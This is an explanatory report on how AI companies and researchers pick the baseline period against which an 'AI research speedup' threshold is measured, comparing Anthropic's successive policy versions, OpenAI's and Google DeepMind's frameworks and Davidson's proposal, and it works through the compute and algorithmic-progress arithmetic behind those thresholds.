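# Choosing the Baseline Period for AI Research Speedup Thresholds

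## What a speedup threshold measures and why it needs a baseline

An AI company reaches its AI research speedup threshold when AI progress runs at some multiple of its former speed, such as two or five times, and the company's own AI systems are a plausible cause. The company then treats those systems as dangerous in a new way and plans stronger precautions. Most other thresholds in company safety policies concern what a single model can do, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, and testers can look for that ability in the model itself. A speedup threshold concerns a rate of progress, so it needs an earlier rate for comparison. The baseline period is the span of time that provides this earlier rate, and its average pace counts as 1x.

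Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains a threshold of this kind, which is met when the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that likely relate to AI automating AI research. On 10 November 2026, the company wrote in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

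METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from the unredacted report. According to Zinner, though, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. When estimates are this close to 2, the choice of baseline can determine whether the threshold counts as crossed.

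### Why companies watch the speed

Protective work does not speed up just because models improve faster. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "adaptation lag" for a state in which safety and governance measures trail behind quickly changing capabilities. Developers may struggle to test and install new safety protocols before the next set of risks appears. Governments may lag further. When the paper came out in April 2025, the British and American AI institutes assessed models only before external release, so a jump in capability inside a company could catch them unaware. The paper estimates that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. A safeguard that takes two years to build arrives after two baseline years of progress if the pace is 1x, and after four if the pace is 2x. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder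 of Anthropic, said in a statement that the speed of progress "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase" (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

A second worry is that faster AI progress may speed up further progress. AI R&D is the research and engineering work that produces better AI systems. If AI systems do part of that work, better systems can do more of it, and the next systems may come sooner. Clymer and colleagues describe two ways this might happen. AI agents might improve their own algorithms and so become better at improving algorithms, or models might generate training data, train on it, and so become better at generating training data. Clymer and colleagues call both routes speculative and are highly uncertain whether either would lead to rapid improvement.

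Davidson (2025) argues in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* that very rapid progress from algorithms alone would remove two conditions that slightly ease competition between AI companies. When progress depends on more computing power, companies have to wait for new chips or investment, and each can estimate roughly how much hardware its rivals own. If better algorithms were enough, no company could rule out that a rival was pulling ahead using the rival's existing hardware.

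Companies are planning precautions in response to these worries. Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, central logs of all critical AI development that AI systems search for threats, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and risk reports open to outside review. In late November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a 14-day wait before any new frontier model may help improve later ones, a measure aimed at the feedback loop. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that he had recommended 60 to 90 days.

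A threshold for rapid progress doesn't need a baseline if it specifies a capability level and a time limit. Clymer and colleagues propose one that is met if agents could improve to catastrophic capabilities within, say, a year, using less than 100 times the training compute of frontier developers and the help of a handful of people. The drawback is that someone must judge in advance whether AI could reach that level, whereas a ratio of two rates can at least be estimated partly from data on past progress.

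### Effective compute and the multiplier

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Software progress is the gain from better algorithms, data and training methods, which let the same amount of calculation produce a more capable model than it did a year earlier. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying training compute by the gain from better algorithms. Aggregate progress is progress from all sources together.

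Suppose a developer uses three times as much compute this year as last, and its algorithms have become three times as efficient. Its effective compute has grown 3 × 3 = 9x. A second year at the same pace would bring the total growth to 9 × 9 = 81x.

Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. In its example, if the baseline is 9x a year, double the rate is something like 81x a year. An increase to 18x a year would double the growth factor but raise the pace only modestly.

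The general rule comes from asking how many baseline years fit into the present year. If a baseline year multiplies effective compute by some factor, then *m* baseline years multiply it by that factor raised to the power *m*. Setting this equal to the growth of the present year and taking logarithms gives the acceleration multiplier:

multiplier = ln(growth now) / ln(growth in the baseline)

If effective compute grows 81x in a year against a baseline of 9x, the speedup is ln 81 / ln 9 = 4.39 / 2.20 = 2. If it grows 18x, the speedup is 2.89 / 2.20, or about 1.3, which is nearly sixteen months of baseline progress in twelve. Doubling times give the same ratio, because effective compute doubles about every 3.8 months at 9x a year and every 1.9 months at 81x.

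Some measures of progress need no logarithm. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps its own version. If an index rises by a roughly steady number of points a year, the multiplier is points per year now divided by points per year in the baseline. This ratio may not match the one from effective compute. An index is also limited by its tests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement.

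### Three things that people call "2x"

"AI has doubled the speed of AI research" can mean that researchers get twice as much done, or that software progress or aggregate progress is twice as fast. These three speedups can differ greatly in size.

Measures of researchers' productivity tend to give the largest speedup figures. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Over the same period, the company's benchmark index grew at 1.9 times its earlier rate. METR treated the poll answers as very weak evidence, since staff gave them with little effort and a gain for one person does not carry over to a whole company. Even a perfectly measured productivity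 gain would differ from the speedup in research progress, because experiments also need compute, and Anthropic notes that doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

Davidson wants companies to track software progress. Many already measure how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, and he would extend the measurement to better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. If the compute requirement used to halve every twelve months, 2x software progress means that it halves every six. His warning sign is three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020–23 pace, within 18 months, which in this example is an 8x reduction. He prefers to use three years' worth because a lucky run of discoveries is less likely to trigger the warning. He considers 3x software progress a dangerous capability in itself. At that pace, the same company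 would get an 8x reduction in a single year from better training algorithms alone.

Anthropic's threshold measures aggregate progress, which includes compute growth, so speeding up software alone produces a smaller aggregate speedup. In the 9x baseline, compute and algorithms each contribute 3x a year. If software progress doubles its pace, algorithms deliver 9x a year. With compute still growing 3x, effective compute grows 27x, and the aggregate multiplier is ln 27 / ln 9 = 1.5. To reach an aggregate 2x through software alone, algorithms would have to deliver 27x a year, which means software progress at three times its baseline pace. In this example, Davidson's 2x warning sign therefore corresponds to an aggregate multiplier of 1.5, and his 3x danger line corresponds to Anthropic's 2x.

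The aggregate multiplier is in fact a weighted average of the compute speedup and the software speedup. Each weight is that component's share of the logarithm of baseline growth:

aggregate multiplier = (compute share × compute speedup) + (software share × software speedup)

In the example, both shares are one half, so 2 = ½ × 1 + ½ × 3. Real periods have different shares, so the same software speedup gives a different aggregate figure when the baseline period changes.

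None of these ratios identifies the cause of a speedup, which could come from hiring more people or buying more chips. So Anthropic and Davidson both require that AI be a plausible source of the acceleration before a 2x speedup meets their thresholds. Davidson would still have a company that measured a 2x speedup pause temporarily while it worked out whether AI was responsible.

### One year, two denominators

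Anthropic roughly estimated, in an earlier version of its policy, that effective compute had grown about 35x a year between early 2018 and early 2024. If effective compute then grew 1,000x in a year, the speedup against that baseline would be ln 1,000 / ln 35 = 6.91 / 3.56, or about 1.9x, just short of a 2x threshold. Against the 9x in the company's later example, the speedup for the same year would be 6.91 / 2.20, or about 3.1x, well above that threshold.

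A slower baseline also lowers the growth a company needs to cross the threshold. Fitting two baseline years into one requires 81x growth if the baseline is 9x a year, and 1,225x if it is 35x. Growth of 81x in a year is a 2x speedup on the slower baseline but only about 1.2x on the faster one. A 5x threshold raises the baseline growth factor to the fifth power, so it requires roughly 59,000x growth in a year on the slower baseline and about 53 million x on the faster one. The 9x figure is an illustration, not a measurement of any particular year, so these calculations show how sensitive the method is to the baseline but not which baseline is right.

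Measuring actual progress raises the same difficulty. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's central estimate that, as of October 2026, the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3x or 3x. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the estimate was 1.9x, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

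Part of that uncertainty comes from the baseline. According to Infobae, METR cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the typical earlier pace was a quarter higher than the pace METR measured in its baseline window, its 2x becomes 1.6x without any change in what the company did in 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates also range from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that the figure drops to 1.4x when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can check only some of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

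The numerator also lags, because benchmark results for finished models reflect research done months earlier, so a confirmed 2x describes the past. Anthropic allows for this by counting a doubling it expects as well as one it observes, and its November determination used that provision. A forecast growth rate still has to be divided by a baseline rate, just as an observed one does.

### Four kinds of baseline

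Those who write thresholds have four kinds of baseline to choose from.

A fixed historical baseline is a period whose dates stay the same once chosen, such as 2018–24 or Davidson's 2020–23.

A recent baseline is a short period close to the date it is chosen, such as the year 2024. METR's window of March 2024 to October 2025 is an example.

A rolling baseline moves forward with the calendar. If the baseline is always the previous year, the pace in 2026 is divided by the pace in 2025, and the pace in 2027 is divided by the pace in 2026.

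A no-AI baseline is an estimate of how fast progress would be now if AI did no AI R&D. Analysts have to infer this rate from other evidence because nobody can observe it. Anthropic's current policy draws on both this idea and the fastest sustained progress the company has seen without significant AI contributions.

A rough calculation from METR's figures shows how a recent baseline and a no-AI baseline can diverge. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI use. On the simplest reading, a company moving at twice its earlier pace gains one extra baseline year of progress per year, 0.8 from AI and 0.2 from everything else. Without AI it would be moving at 1.2 times its earlier pace, so its speedup is 2 against the recent baseline but about 1.7 (2 / 1.2) against the no-AI baseline. The 80% is very uncertain, and the calculation ignores any help AI was already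 giving between March 2024 and October 2025.

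## The baselines written into company frameworks and proposals

Anthropic has used three different baselines for its speedup threshold since October 2024. It began with the average pace of progress in 2018–2024, moved to an estimate of the pace without AI, and then combined that estimate with the fastest progress it had seen before AI contributed much. OpenAI's baseline is 2024, and Davidson's is 2020–23. Google DeepMind uses "historical rates" without giving dates.

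### Anthropic's 2018–2024 average

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the first version, of September 2023, had a threshold for models that could replicate and adapt autonomously. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded this to a checkpoint, which prompts more testing but does not automatically bring in stronger safeguards. It also added a threshold for AI R&D. Anthropic said it did so because rapid and unpredictable advances might outrun its ability to evaluate and address new risks, and because a model that could speed up AI research might be an early sign that models could automate research in other fields.

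A model could cross the 2024 threshold in two ways. It could take over the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely, or it could make effective compute grow dramatically faster, which Anthropic called a "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic counted the acceleration as dramatic if one year's growth equalled two years' growth at "the average rate of progress during the period of early 2018 to early 2024".

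The calculation used the growth of the world's most capable model, whoever built it. Anthropic included no separate test of what caused the growth, so on a literal reading a rival's sudden jump in spending on chips could have met the threshold. The company could count projected as well as observed growth.

Anthropic put the 2018–2024 average at about 35x a year by multiplying three estimates in a footnote: 4.2x a year for growth in the compute used to train frontier models from about 2018 to May 2024, 2.8x a year for better language model algorithms, and 3x for post-training enhancements. These enhancements are improvements that developers add after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting. The three estimates multiply to 35.3x.

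The inputs are less certain than the arithmetic. Anthropic took the figures for compute and algorithms from Epoch AI's published work, but it labelled the 3x for post-training an "informal estimate". Elsewhere in the same policy, it had no metric for the effect of post-training improvements, so it tracked them by elapsed time and retested models after six months of them. If the true post-training figure were 2x a year, the baseline would be about 24x and a doubled pace would mean growth of about 550x. If it were 4x, the baseline would be 47x and a doubled pace would mean about 2,200x.

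Anthropic also rounded the doubled pace of 1,225x to "~1000x", which is a speedup of 1.94x rather than 2x. Someone using the rounded number would therefore have declared the threshold crossed slightly earlier than someone using the definition. The difference is small, but METR's estimate of 1.97x from Anthropic's August 2026 report would fall between the two, though it uses a different measure of progress.

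In practice, Anthropic did not have to calculate any of this for each model. If a model could not perform a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, Anthropic considered both ways of crossing the threshold ruled out. It would use the 2018–2024 baseline only after models had passed that checkpoint.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), in force from 31 March 2025, split the threshold into AI R&D-4, the automation of an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5, the dramatic acceleration. AI R&D-4 called for the protections Anthropic had already planned for its next tier of models. AI R&D-5 called for at least the stronger tier above, which would protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft by state-level attackers. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from May, defines the acceleration as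 the 2024 policy did, with the same dates and the same 35x and 1,000x figures.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, AI R&D-4. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later it replaced the whole scheme.

### Version 3.0 keeps the dates and drops the unit

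Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented it as a response to what the company had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years. Most of the changes concerned who has to act. Anthropic had previously committed to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It now separated its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that a company that paused alone could let developers with weaker protections set the pace.

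The definition of the speedup threshold became shorter in the process. Anthropic now called it a "working operationalization", and a model would meet it if the company determined that the model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic kept nearly the same dates but dropped the 35x and 1,000x figures, the term "effective compute" and the reference to the world's most capable model. Outsiders with public data could at least try to estimate the quantity in earlier versions. The new version gives a period and a ratio but doesn't specify what progress consists of or how to add it up.

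The company also replaced its 2025 wording about growth that it "observed or projected" with February 2026 wording about what a model "could" do. Applying the newer wording means imagining a model's effect on a trend instead of looking at the trend itself.

Two of Anthropic's commitments now depend on this judgement, because the company uses the same threshold to define a "highly capable" model. If it reports on such a model and heavily redacts the report, at least one outside reviewer must see a much fuller version and comment publicly. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it commits to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A baseline that makes the speedup look smaller can therefore postpone both obligations.

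### Version 3.1 and the ambiguity about what doubles

Readers of version 3.0 pointed out that "two years of progress in one" could mean either that aggregate AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In version 3.1, effective 2 April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of aggregate capabilities.

Anthropic described two ways of meeting the threshold. The first was for its models to be able to fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defined as within a factor of five. This route compares AI with people, so it needs no baseline period. The second was "dramatic acceleration", which had two conditions. Anthropic had to observe or expect progress at double "the rate we'd expect" if AI were not contributing significantly to AI R&D, and it had to be plausible that the doubling was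 substantially due to the automation of research or engineering rather than to more staff, more compute or general productivity.

In April 2026, Anthropic replaced the dates 2018–2024 with a no-AI baseline. It called the revision minor and said that it did not significantly change the substance of the policy. The changelog describes the changes as mostly clarifications, but also mentions "some substantive changes" to the threshold, which it says better reflect the company's underlying intent. Neither account explains why Anthropic dropped the dates.

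The change was larger than "minor" suggests. Two analysts who agree on the measure of progress will look at the same years under a dated baseline, but under a no-AI baseline they also have to agree on how fast progress would be without AI researchers. The 9x in Anthropic's new footnote is only an illustration, so it does not settle this.

The phrase "the rate we'd expect" could refer to two baselines. The counterfactual baseline is how fast the company would progress today with its present staff and chips but without AI. The forecast baseline extends the trend from before AI helped much. If a company doubles its research staff and chips, and this alone raises its pace by 30%, the counterfactual baseline also rises by 30%. The forecast baseline doesn't change, so the extra staff and chips increase the multiplier.

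Anthropic's condition about causes fits the forecast reading better. A separate check on headcount and compute is essential if the baseline is an old trend, but it adds little if the baseline already includes today's staff and chips, because most of the excess must then come from AI. However, the question that led to the next revision only arises on the counterfactual reading, so people inside or outside the company seem to have understood the sentence that way too.

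### Version 3.4 adds the fastest pace seen before

Versions 3.2 and 3.3, of April and May 2026, did not change the speedup threshold. Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, revised it to settle the case where overall AI progress is steady or slowing, but Anthropic estimates that it would be far slower without advanced AI tools. Under the April wording, AI could be doubling the pace relative to the no-AI estimate even if the pace itself did not rise.

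Anthropic decided not to count a speedup from AI that is offset by slowdowns from other causes. It reasoned that if the slowdowns kept offsetting the speedup, there could be a strong argument for expecting the trend to continue and not accelerate. The company wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves AI ever faster, but admitted that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

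The July wording requires double the rate of progress compared to "both the rate we'd expect and the fastest rate of extended progress" that Anthropic has observed in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D. Since the pace has to be double each of the two, the higher one sets the bar:

pace needed = 2 × (the larger of the expected no-AI pace and the fastest extended no-AI pace on record)

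Suppose a company's fastest extended progress before AI helped much was 10 points a year on a capability index. Compute growth then slows, and the company estimates that without AI it would now progress at 5 points a year. With AI, it progresses at 10. That is 2x the no-AI estimate, which meets the numerical condition in version 3.1, but only 1x the earlier record. Version 3.4 requires 20 points a year, twice that record, so AI would have to contribute 15 points a year instead of 5.

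If the company instead buys so many chips that it would expect 14 points a year without AI, that estimate becomes the larger number and the threshold rises to 28. Given the same estimates, version 3.4 never triggers earlier than version 3.1, and it triggers later whenever the record exceeds the estimate. Whether the threshold can safely leave out a steady pace that depends on AI is a separate question.

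A footnote defines "extended" as "over at least three model generations". This condition applies only to the earlier record, not to the new acceleration, and it prevents one exceptional release from permanently raising the threshold. Suppose a company releases a new generation every six months, and its index rises by 6, 14, 7, 9 and 8 points with successive releases. If a single step could set the record, the record would be 14 points in six months, and the company would need 28 to double it. The averages over three consecutive steps are 9, 10 and 8, so the fastest extended pace is 10 points and the company needs 20.

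Anthropic sets no minimum duration for the doubled pace. It can act on an expected doubling, so it does not have to wait for a full year of results.

The record also counts only progress made when AI did not contribute significantly, but Anthropic's policy gives neither a cutoff for "significant" nor a date when AI's contributions reached it. METR suspects that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was, a baseline taken from those years would understate the record that the July wording calls for, and an analyst would have to look for a faster period before 2023.

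Anthropic also tightened the condition about causes. In April, the continuing trend only had to be one that "could lead to even greater acceleration". Since July, it has to be one that "seems likely to lead" to it. A company that found a clean doubling but expected the extra speed to level off would therefore have a stronger case under the July wording for not declaring the threshold crossed.

The wording allows Anthropic to reach different conclusions about a model and about the company as a whole. On 9 November 2026, the day before it told investors that it had met the threshold, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the safety report that accompanies the model) that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner argues that both can be true, since the system card covers one model and the investor filing covers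 where the company expects its research to go.

In an earlier amendment to the share prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it might soon reach the threshold and was considering updating the policy to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The company also acknowledged that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to do so in time in future. A company that notices an acceleration late may by then regard some of it as normal and include it in the baseline.

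### OpenAI's year 2024

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for severe risks. Version 2, published in April 2025, has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical, and both refer to 2024.

A model reaches High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline". The threshold is defined in terms of productivity, the reading that Anthropic ruled out for its own threshold in April 2026. OpenAI doesn't attach a multiple to it, and how much an extra engineer helps a researcher varies with the kind of work. Researchers who joined after 2024 have no output at OpenAI from that year, so the baseline is probably best read as what the same person would have managed with the tools of 2024. Those tools already included AI, so this is not a no-AI baseline.

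A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold when it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI takes to mean fully automated AI R&D. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent, which requires no comparison with an earlier period. The lagging indicator is that the model causes a generational improvement in one fifth of the wall-clock time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months".

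OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, and its example of the faster pace is one such step in four weeks. The Critical pace is five times the 2024 rate, so the implied baseline is one step in about twenty weeks, or two to three a year. At the Critical pace, a company would get about thirteen a year, and three months would contain roughly fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate.

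Measuring speedup in wall-clock time avoids the need to estimate effective compute or take logarithms. Making equivalent progress in a fifth of the time is a 5x speedup whether the gains came from chips or algorithms, so the ratio measures aggregate progress. However, "equivalent" is hard to judge, because someone has to decide whether a new model is as far ahead of its predecessor as o3 was of o1, and the two newer models may differ in skills that the older pair didn't have.

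OpenAI's 5x also can't be compared with Anthropic's 2x without converting the baselines. For illustration, if progress in 2024 ran at 1.5 times the 2018–2024 average, OpenAI's 5x would be 7.5x on the baseline that Anthropic used until April 2026. If it ran at 0.8 times the average, the 5x would be 4x.

### Google DeepMind's "historical rates"

Version 1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, described a level at which a model could significantly accelerate research at a leading AI laboratory. It gave the example of a 3x improvement in the pace of algorithmic progress but did not specify a baseline period for the comparison.

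In version 2 (February 2025), DeepMind dropped the number and instead described the concern as a model whose use results in AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Versions 3.0 and 3.1 also refer to "historical rates" without dates or a multiple. Like Anthropic, DeepMind has a separate level for full automation, in which AI does, at about the same cost, the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, and that level needs no baseline.

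The open wording leaves for later which history to use and how much acceleration is substantial. If effective compute grew 200x in a year, the speedup would be about 1.5x against a baseline of 35x a year and about 2.4x against a baseline of 9x. A company could reasonably call the second speedup substantial but hesitate over the first. DeepMind avoids one problem that Anthropic ran into, because a threshold without figures never needs revising when an estimate turns out to be poor. But outsiders cannot tell in advance when the threshold should be triggered, and the company will choose the baseline already knowing what each choice would imply.

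### Davidson's 2020–23 and the unused middle case

Davidson's proposal is more specific than DeepMind's and narrower than Anthropic's, since he counts only software progress and compares it with 2020–23. Anthropic's figures for 2018–2024 can roughly place his 2x warning sign and 3x danger line on an aggregate scale. Multiplying the algorithmic and post-training gains gives software progress of 2.8 × 3 = 8.4x a year. If software progressed three times as fast and compute kept growing 4.2x a year, effective compute would grow 8.4³ × 4.2, or about 2,500x, a year. Against the 35x baseline, this is an aggregate speedup of about 2.2x. Davidson's danger line would therefore come slightly after the doubling that Anthropic's 2025 policy described, and his warning sign would come at about 1.6x. These placements are approximate because the conversion uses a software rate from a slightly different period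 and an informal 3x estimate of post-training gains.

Davidson's warning sign requires three years' worth of progress within 18 months, so it sets a duration as well as a ratio. A company that ran at twice the baseline pace for six months would have made one baseline year of progress and would not yet have met his test. Under Anthropic's July 2026 wording, six months at that rate could be enough if the company expected the pace to hold.

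The period 2020–2024 is a useful middle case for calculations, although none of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Davidson uses it as a baseline. It starts in the same year as Davidson's period, ends in the year OpenAI uses, and leaves out the first two years of Anthropic's original average, when developers were training much smaller models than by 2024.

The table sets the texts side by side.

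| Document | Baseline | Multiple | What is measured | How long it must last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | Average of early 2018 to early 2024, put at about 35x a year | 2x | Effective training compute of the world's most capable model | One year, observed or projected |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | 2018–2024 | 2x | "AI progress", with no unit | One year, as a judgement of what a model could do |
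| Anthropic, versions 3.1 to 3.3 (April to July 2026) | Pace expected without significant AI contributions | 2x | Aggregate AI capabilities | No minimum; observed or expected |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | The higher of the expected pace and the fastest extended pace, both without significant AI contributions | 2x | Aggregate AI capabilities | No minimum for the new pace; at least three model generations for the fastest earlier pace |
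| OpenAI, version 2, High (April 2025) | Researchers' 2024 baseline | None; equivalent to a mid-career engineer as assistant for each researcher | Researchers' productivity | Not specified |
| OpenAI, version 2, Critical (April 2025) | Time that equivalent progress took in 2024 | 5x | Wall-clock time for a generational model improvement | Several months |
| Google DeepMind, version 1 (May 2024) | Not specified | 3x, as an example | Pace of algorithmic progress | Not specified |
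| Google DeepMind, versions 2 to 3.1 (from February 2025) | "Historical rates", undated | None; "substantially" faster | AI progress | Not specified |
| Davidson (2025) | 2020–23 | 2x as a warning sign, 3x as a danger line | Software progress | 18 months for the warning sign |

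## Compute growth inside the baseline period

Every baseline that counts aggregate progress includes growth from bigger training runs. On public figures, bigger runs supplied about two fifths of the logarithmic growth in effective compute between 2018 and 2024 if post-training gains are included at the 3x a year that Anthropic assumed, and nearer three fifths if those gains are excluded. The larger this share, the more AI-assisted research has to speed up before a company reaches a 2x speedup in aggregate progress.

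### Training compute in each period

Most public figures on training compute come from Epoch AI, which estimates the arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train each model and fits exponential trends to the estimates. For models that ranked in the top ten by compute at release, Epoch AI found growth of 4.2x a year from about 2018 to May 2024 (90% confidence interval 3.6x to 4.9x). Anthropic used the 4.2x figure in its footnote. For the ten largest language models, growth was 5.0x a year from mid-2020 to May 2024 (3.1x to 7.3x). Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, still gives 5x a year since 2020, and one of its research summaries gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x.

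The figure closest to a rate for 2024 alone covers February 2022 to May 2024. Epoch AI estimates that compute grew 4.4x a year over that period, with an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. The estimate covers a broader set of "notable" models, including highly cited and widely used ones. A single year contains too few large runs to give a much better estimate. When Epoch AI's analysts test for a change of slope, they don't allow segments with fewer than ten models.

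A cruder check compares the largest known training runs on either side of 2024. Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. Tenfold growth in nineteen months is about 4.3x a year, though two models aren't enough to tell how much of that growth happened in 2024.

The choice of models changes the growth rate more than the choice of dates does. Epoch AI left two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, out of its 4.2x-a-year estimate because their training used enormous amounts of compute on simulated games. Including them raises the starting point and lowers growth since 2018 to 3.3x a year. Restricting the list to the ten largest language models raises the rate to about 10x a year, based on a single trend from June 2017 to May 2024. Anthropic's 2024 wording, "the world's most capable model",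 doesn't settle which list applies, since an analyst could defend either a language model or AlphaGo Zero as the most capable system at the start of 2018.

### Small starting runs and rising budgets

Compute for language models grew so fast at first because it started from a low level. Developers were already using far more compute for other kinds of AI, and language models caught up with the overall frontier around the time of OpenAI's GPT-3 in mid-2020. Growth then slowed. If it averaged about 10x a year over the whole period and 5x after mid-2020, it must have been somewhat over 20x a year before that. A baseline that starts in 2018 and tracks language models therefore includes about two years of catch-up growth.

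Training compute growth for frontier models of all kinds slowed earlier, around 2018. Epoch AI suggests that researchers had been running experiments that were small for the hardware available. Once they saw that larger models worked better, they could scale up quickly on modest clusters, until runs beyond about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters and better chips. Epoch AI says it is not confident in this explanation.

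After 2020, a few models largely determine the growth rate. Training GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ in March 2023, and Gemini Ultra took 5 × 10²⁵ nine months later. From GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra, compute grew about 167-fold in three and a half years, or 4.3x a year. Measuring only to GPT-4 gives 4.5x a year.

Higher spending drove much of this growth in compute. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs rose 2.4x a year from 2016 (95% interval 2.0x to 3.1x). Epoch AI breaks down compute growth since 2018 into more chips (1.69x a year), longer runs (1.53x) and faster chips (1.41x). On a log scale, more chips account for about two fifths of the growth and longer runs for a third.

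Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that training compute has grown 4.8x a year since 2020, with run length growing about 1.4x a year, and considers runs much longer than a year unlikely. If run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute growth would drop to about 3.4x a year (4.8 / 1.4). A 2020–2024 baseline therefore includes a source of growth that developers will probably exhaust.

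### What better algorithms added

Anthropic's figure of 2.8x a year for algorithms comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard text-prediction tests. They then fitted a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data, and added a term that gives both more weight the later a model was published. From this fit, they estimated that newer methods halved the compute needed for the same performance every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 2.7x a year, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x.

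This is an average over eleven years, so it can't give separate rates for 2018–2024, 2020–2024 and 2024. Ho and colleagues tested whether progress sped up after various cutoff years from 2016 to 2020, and only the 2017 cutoff made a pronounced difference. They warn that their method has too little statistical power to detect small changes and can't give reliable results for short periods. An analyst who wants a 2024 baseline has to use either the long-run average or a company's private measurements.

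The average itself may be too high. To account for the gains, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each improvement saved. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7x gain over an LSTM, a type of network common before the transformer (the design behind today's language models). Combining the improvements gave only 7.9x.

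Most of the remaining gain appeared only at larger scale. In Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loose performance target and 29 times at a stricter one that required more compute. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimate total gains of 3,360x since 2012, or about 2.1x a year, compared with the 22,000x that Ho and colleagues' rate implies. The move to the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data account for 88% of the gain on a log scale, and both save more as training runs grow.

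The paper's results are extrapolated far beyond its largest model, which had about 29 million parameters. Its experiments could not cover every innovation, and the total is sensitive to the estimate of the LSTM's scaling. But if the results are broadly right, part of the 2.8x attributed to algorithms between 2018 and 2024 depended on compute growth, and the two factors in Anthropic's multiplication are not independent.

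### Rebuilding the 35x

Anthropic's 35x a year is the product of 4.2x from compute, 2.8x from algorithms and 3x from post-training. Outsiders can check the first two, which together give 11.8x a year, but no public dataset confirms the 3x for post-training. The table applies the same method to the other periods.

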